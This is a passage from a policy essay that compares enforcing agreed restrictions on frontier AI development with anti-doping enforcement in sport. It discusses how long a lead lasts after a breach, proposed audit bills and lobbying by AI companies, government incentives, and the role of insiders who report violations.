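Suppose a breach gives a developer a two-month lead, and each new generation of models multiplies that lead by ρ. After five more generations, the lead is 2ρ^5 months, which is about two days if ρ is 0.5 and 1.2 months if ρ is 0.9. If better models speed up the next round of research enough to make ρ 1.1, the lead grows to 3.2 months. Pachocki wrote for OpenAI that he expects the next few years' systems "to increasingly drive their own development", which would raise ρ.

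Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the promise of a lasting technological lead is false. Rivals copy one another, which pushes ρ down. But when rivals copy a forbidden model, the capability spreads to more companies, even though the first offender loses its lead. Nobody can reverse that spread the way a sports federation can correct a result by removing the cheat's name. Persistence therefore makes penalties much harder to design. The length of the lead is far more uncertain.

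### Who controls entry

Chwang thinks doping is a trivial problem compared with pollution, because a sports league clearly has the authority to set rules for its players and nobody has comparable authority over clean air. The AI market is closer to pollution in this respect. Its nearest equivalent to a sports federation is the Frontier Model Forum, which every major frontier developer except xAI has joined. According to Lawfare, the Forum has no legal powers, compulsory membership or government oversight. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested an international inspectorate and perhaps an agreed yearly limit on capability growth, neither of which exists.

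A government can control entry to its own market, and the US government has already used that kind of power. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Licensed auditors would check these developers every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day, so a 90-day violation would cost at most $90 million, or 0.18% of annual revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales.

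Control over the market would still leave a large gap in enforcement, because a developer that can't sell a model can still use it for research. A banned sprinter, by contrast, gains nothing from steroids because she can't race. Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The lack of a gatekeeper makes enforcement harder today, and a national law could fix only part of the problem.

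### Who writes the rules

AI companies help to write their own rules, whereas athletes mostly receive theirs from others. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). In the autumn, the press obtained a leaked draft of a federal bill that the company had shared with congressional offices. The bill would let a court halt a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Companies could pay their auditors directly as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

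Under this draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that nothing milder would work, and each order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, objects that this makes the power very hard to use. He concedes that Anthropic has reason to fear giving wide discretion to an administration that has been hostile to it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that developers could write and loosen their own safety criteria, according to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026). The group welcomed the access the draft gives to evaluators. Anthropic promised to revise the section that would override state laws. The word "imminent" is the biggest obstacle to enforcing a shared restriction, because a company could break a waiting period without creating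 a danger a judge would call imminent.

People who negotiate their own penalties may get lighter ones. Baseball players negotiate their drug rules through a union, and their ban for a first steroid offense is about an eighth as long as the usual one under the World Anti-Doping Code. Baseball differs from Olympic sport in other ways too, so this comparison is only a rough test.

Regulators still need the companies' expertise. A rule on chain-of-thought training would probably be bad if an agency wrote it without asking anyone who does that training. A legislature can take technical advice from companies and keep decisions about penalties and auditors for itself. The companies' influence probably makes enforcement weaker, but this is easier to correct than an illegal advantage that persists.

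### What governments stand to gain

Russia corrupted a laboratory and used its security service to win medals, and governments expect much more from AI than from sport. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft paper on technology races, quotes China's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030 and an American commission's view that the United States "must win" the competition. A government that believes this may protect a company that breaks a shared restriction, or order the company to break it. Even ordinary commercial pressure can defeat self-regulation, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, which gives the example of Boeing hiding the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus.

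High stakes also give governments a reason to watch one another closely. Scher's list of ways to verify research restrictions includes intercepted communications, financial intelligence and informants, which states would be unlikely to use on this scale to catch doping athletes. Governments also want to avoid losing control of AI themselves, and they have no similar fear of doping. State interest therefore makes cheating more likely but also somewhat easier to detect. The effect on cheating is probably larger, especially between the United States and China, but the evidence for this is mostly governments' statements about their aims.

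### Closer matches than the athlete

An AI company is more like a cycling team than a lone rider. A team employs doctors, coaches and managers, so many people can learn of a doping programme and later reveal it, as Lance Armstrong's teammates did when they testified. But a cycling team can't race if the organisers refuse to let it start, while an AI company doesn't need an organiser's permission to compete. An AI company can also carry the gains from breaking a restriction into its later models, whereas riders can't pass on the physical effects of doping to new recruits.

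AI companies are more like BALCO, the steroid supplier, than like athletes in their technical secrecy and in being able to serve any number of customers. But BALCO did not compete in races, and when an AI company breaks a waiting period, outsiders have nothing to analyse like the syringe that exposed BALCO's drug.

The Russian anti-doping system is the closest parallel to AI on the problems that matter most. The people under suspicion controlled the samples and the data, a government protected them, and outsiders learned the truth from insiders. An employee who could prove that her AI company had broken a shared waiting period would face the same problem Vitaly Stepanov had when he first wrote to WADA, because no authority has the job of enforcing such a period.
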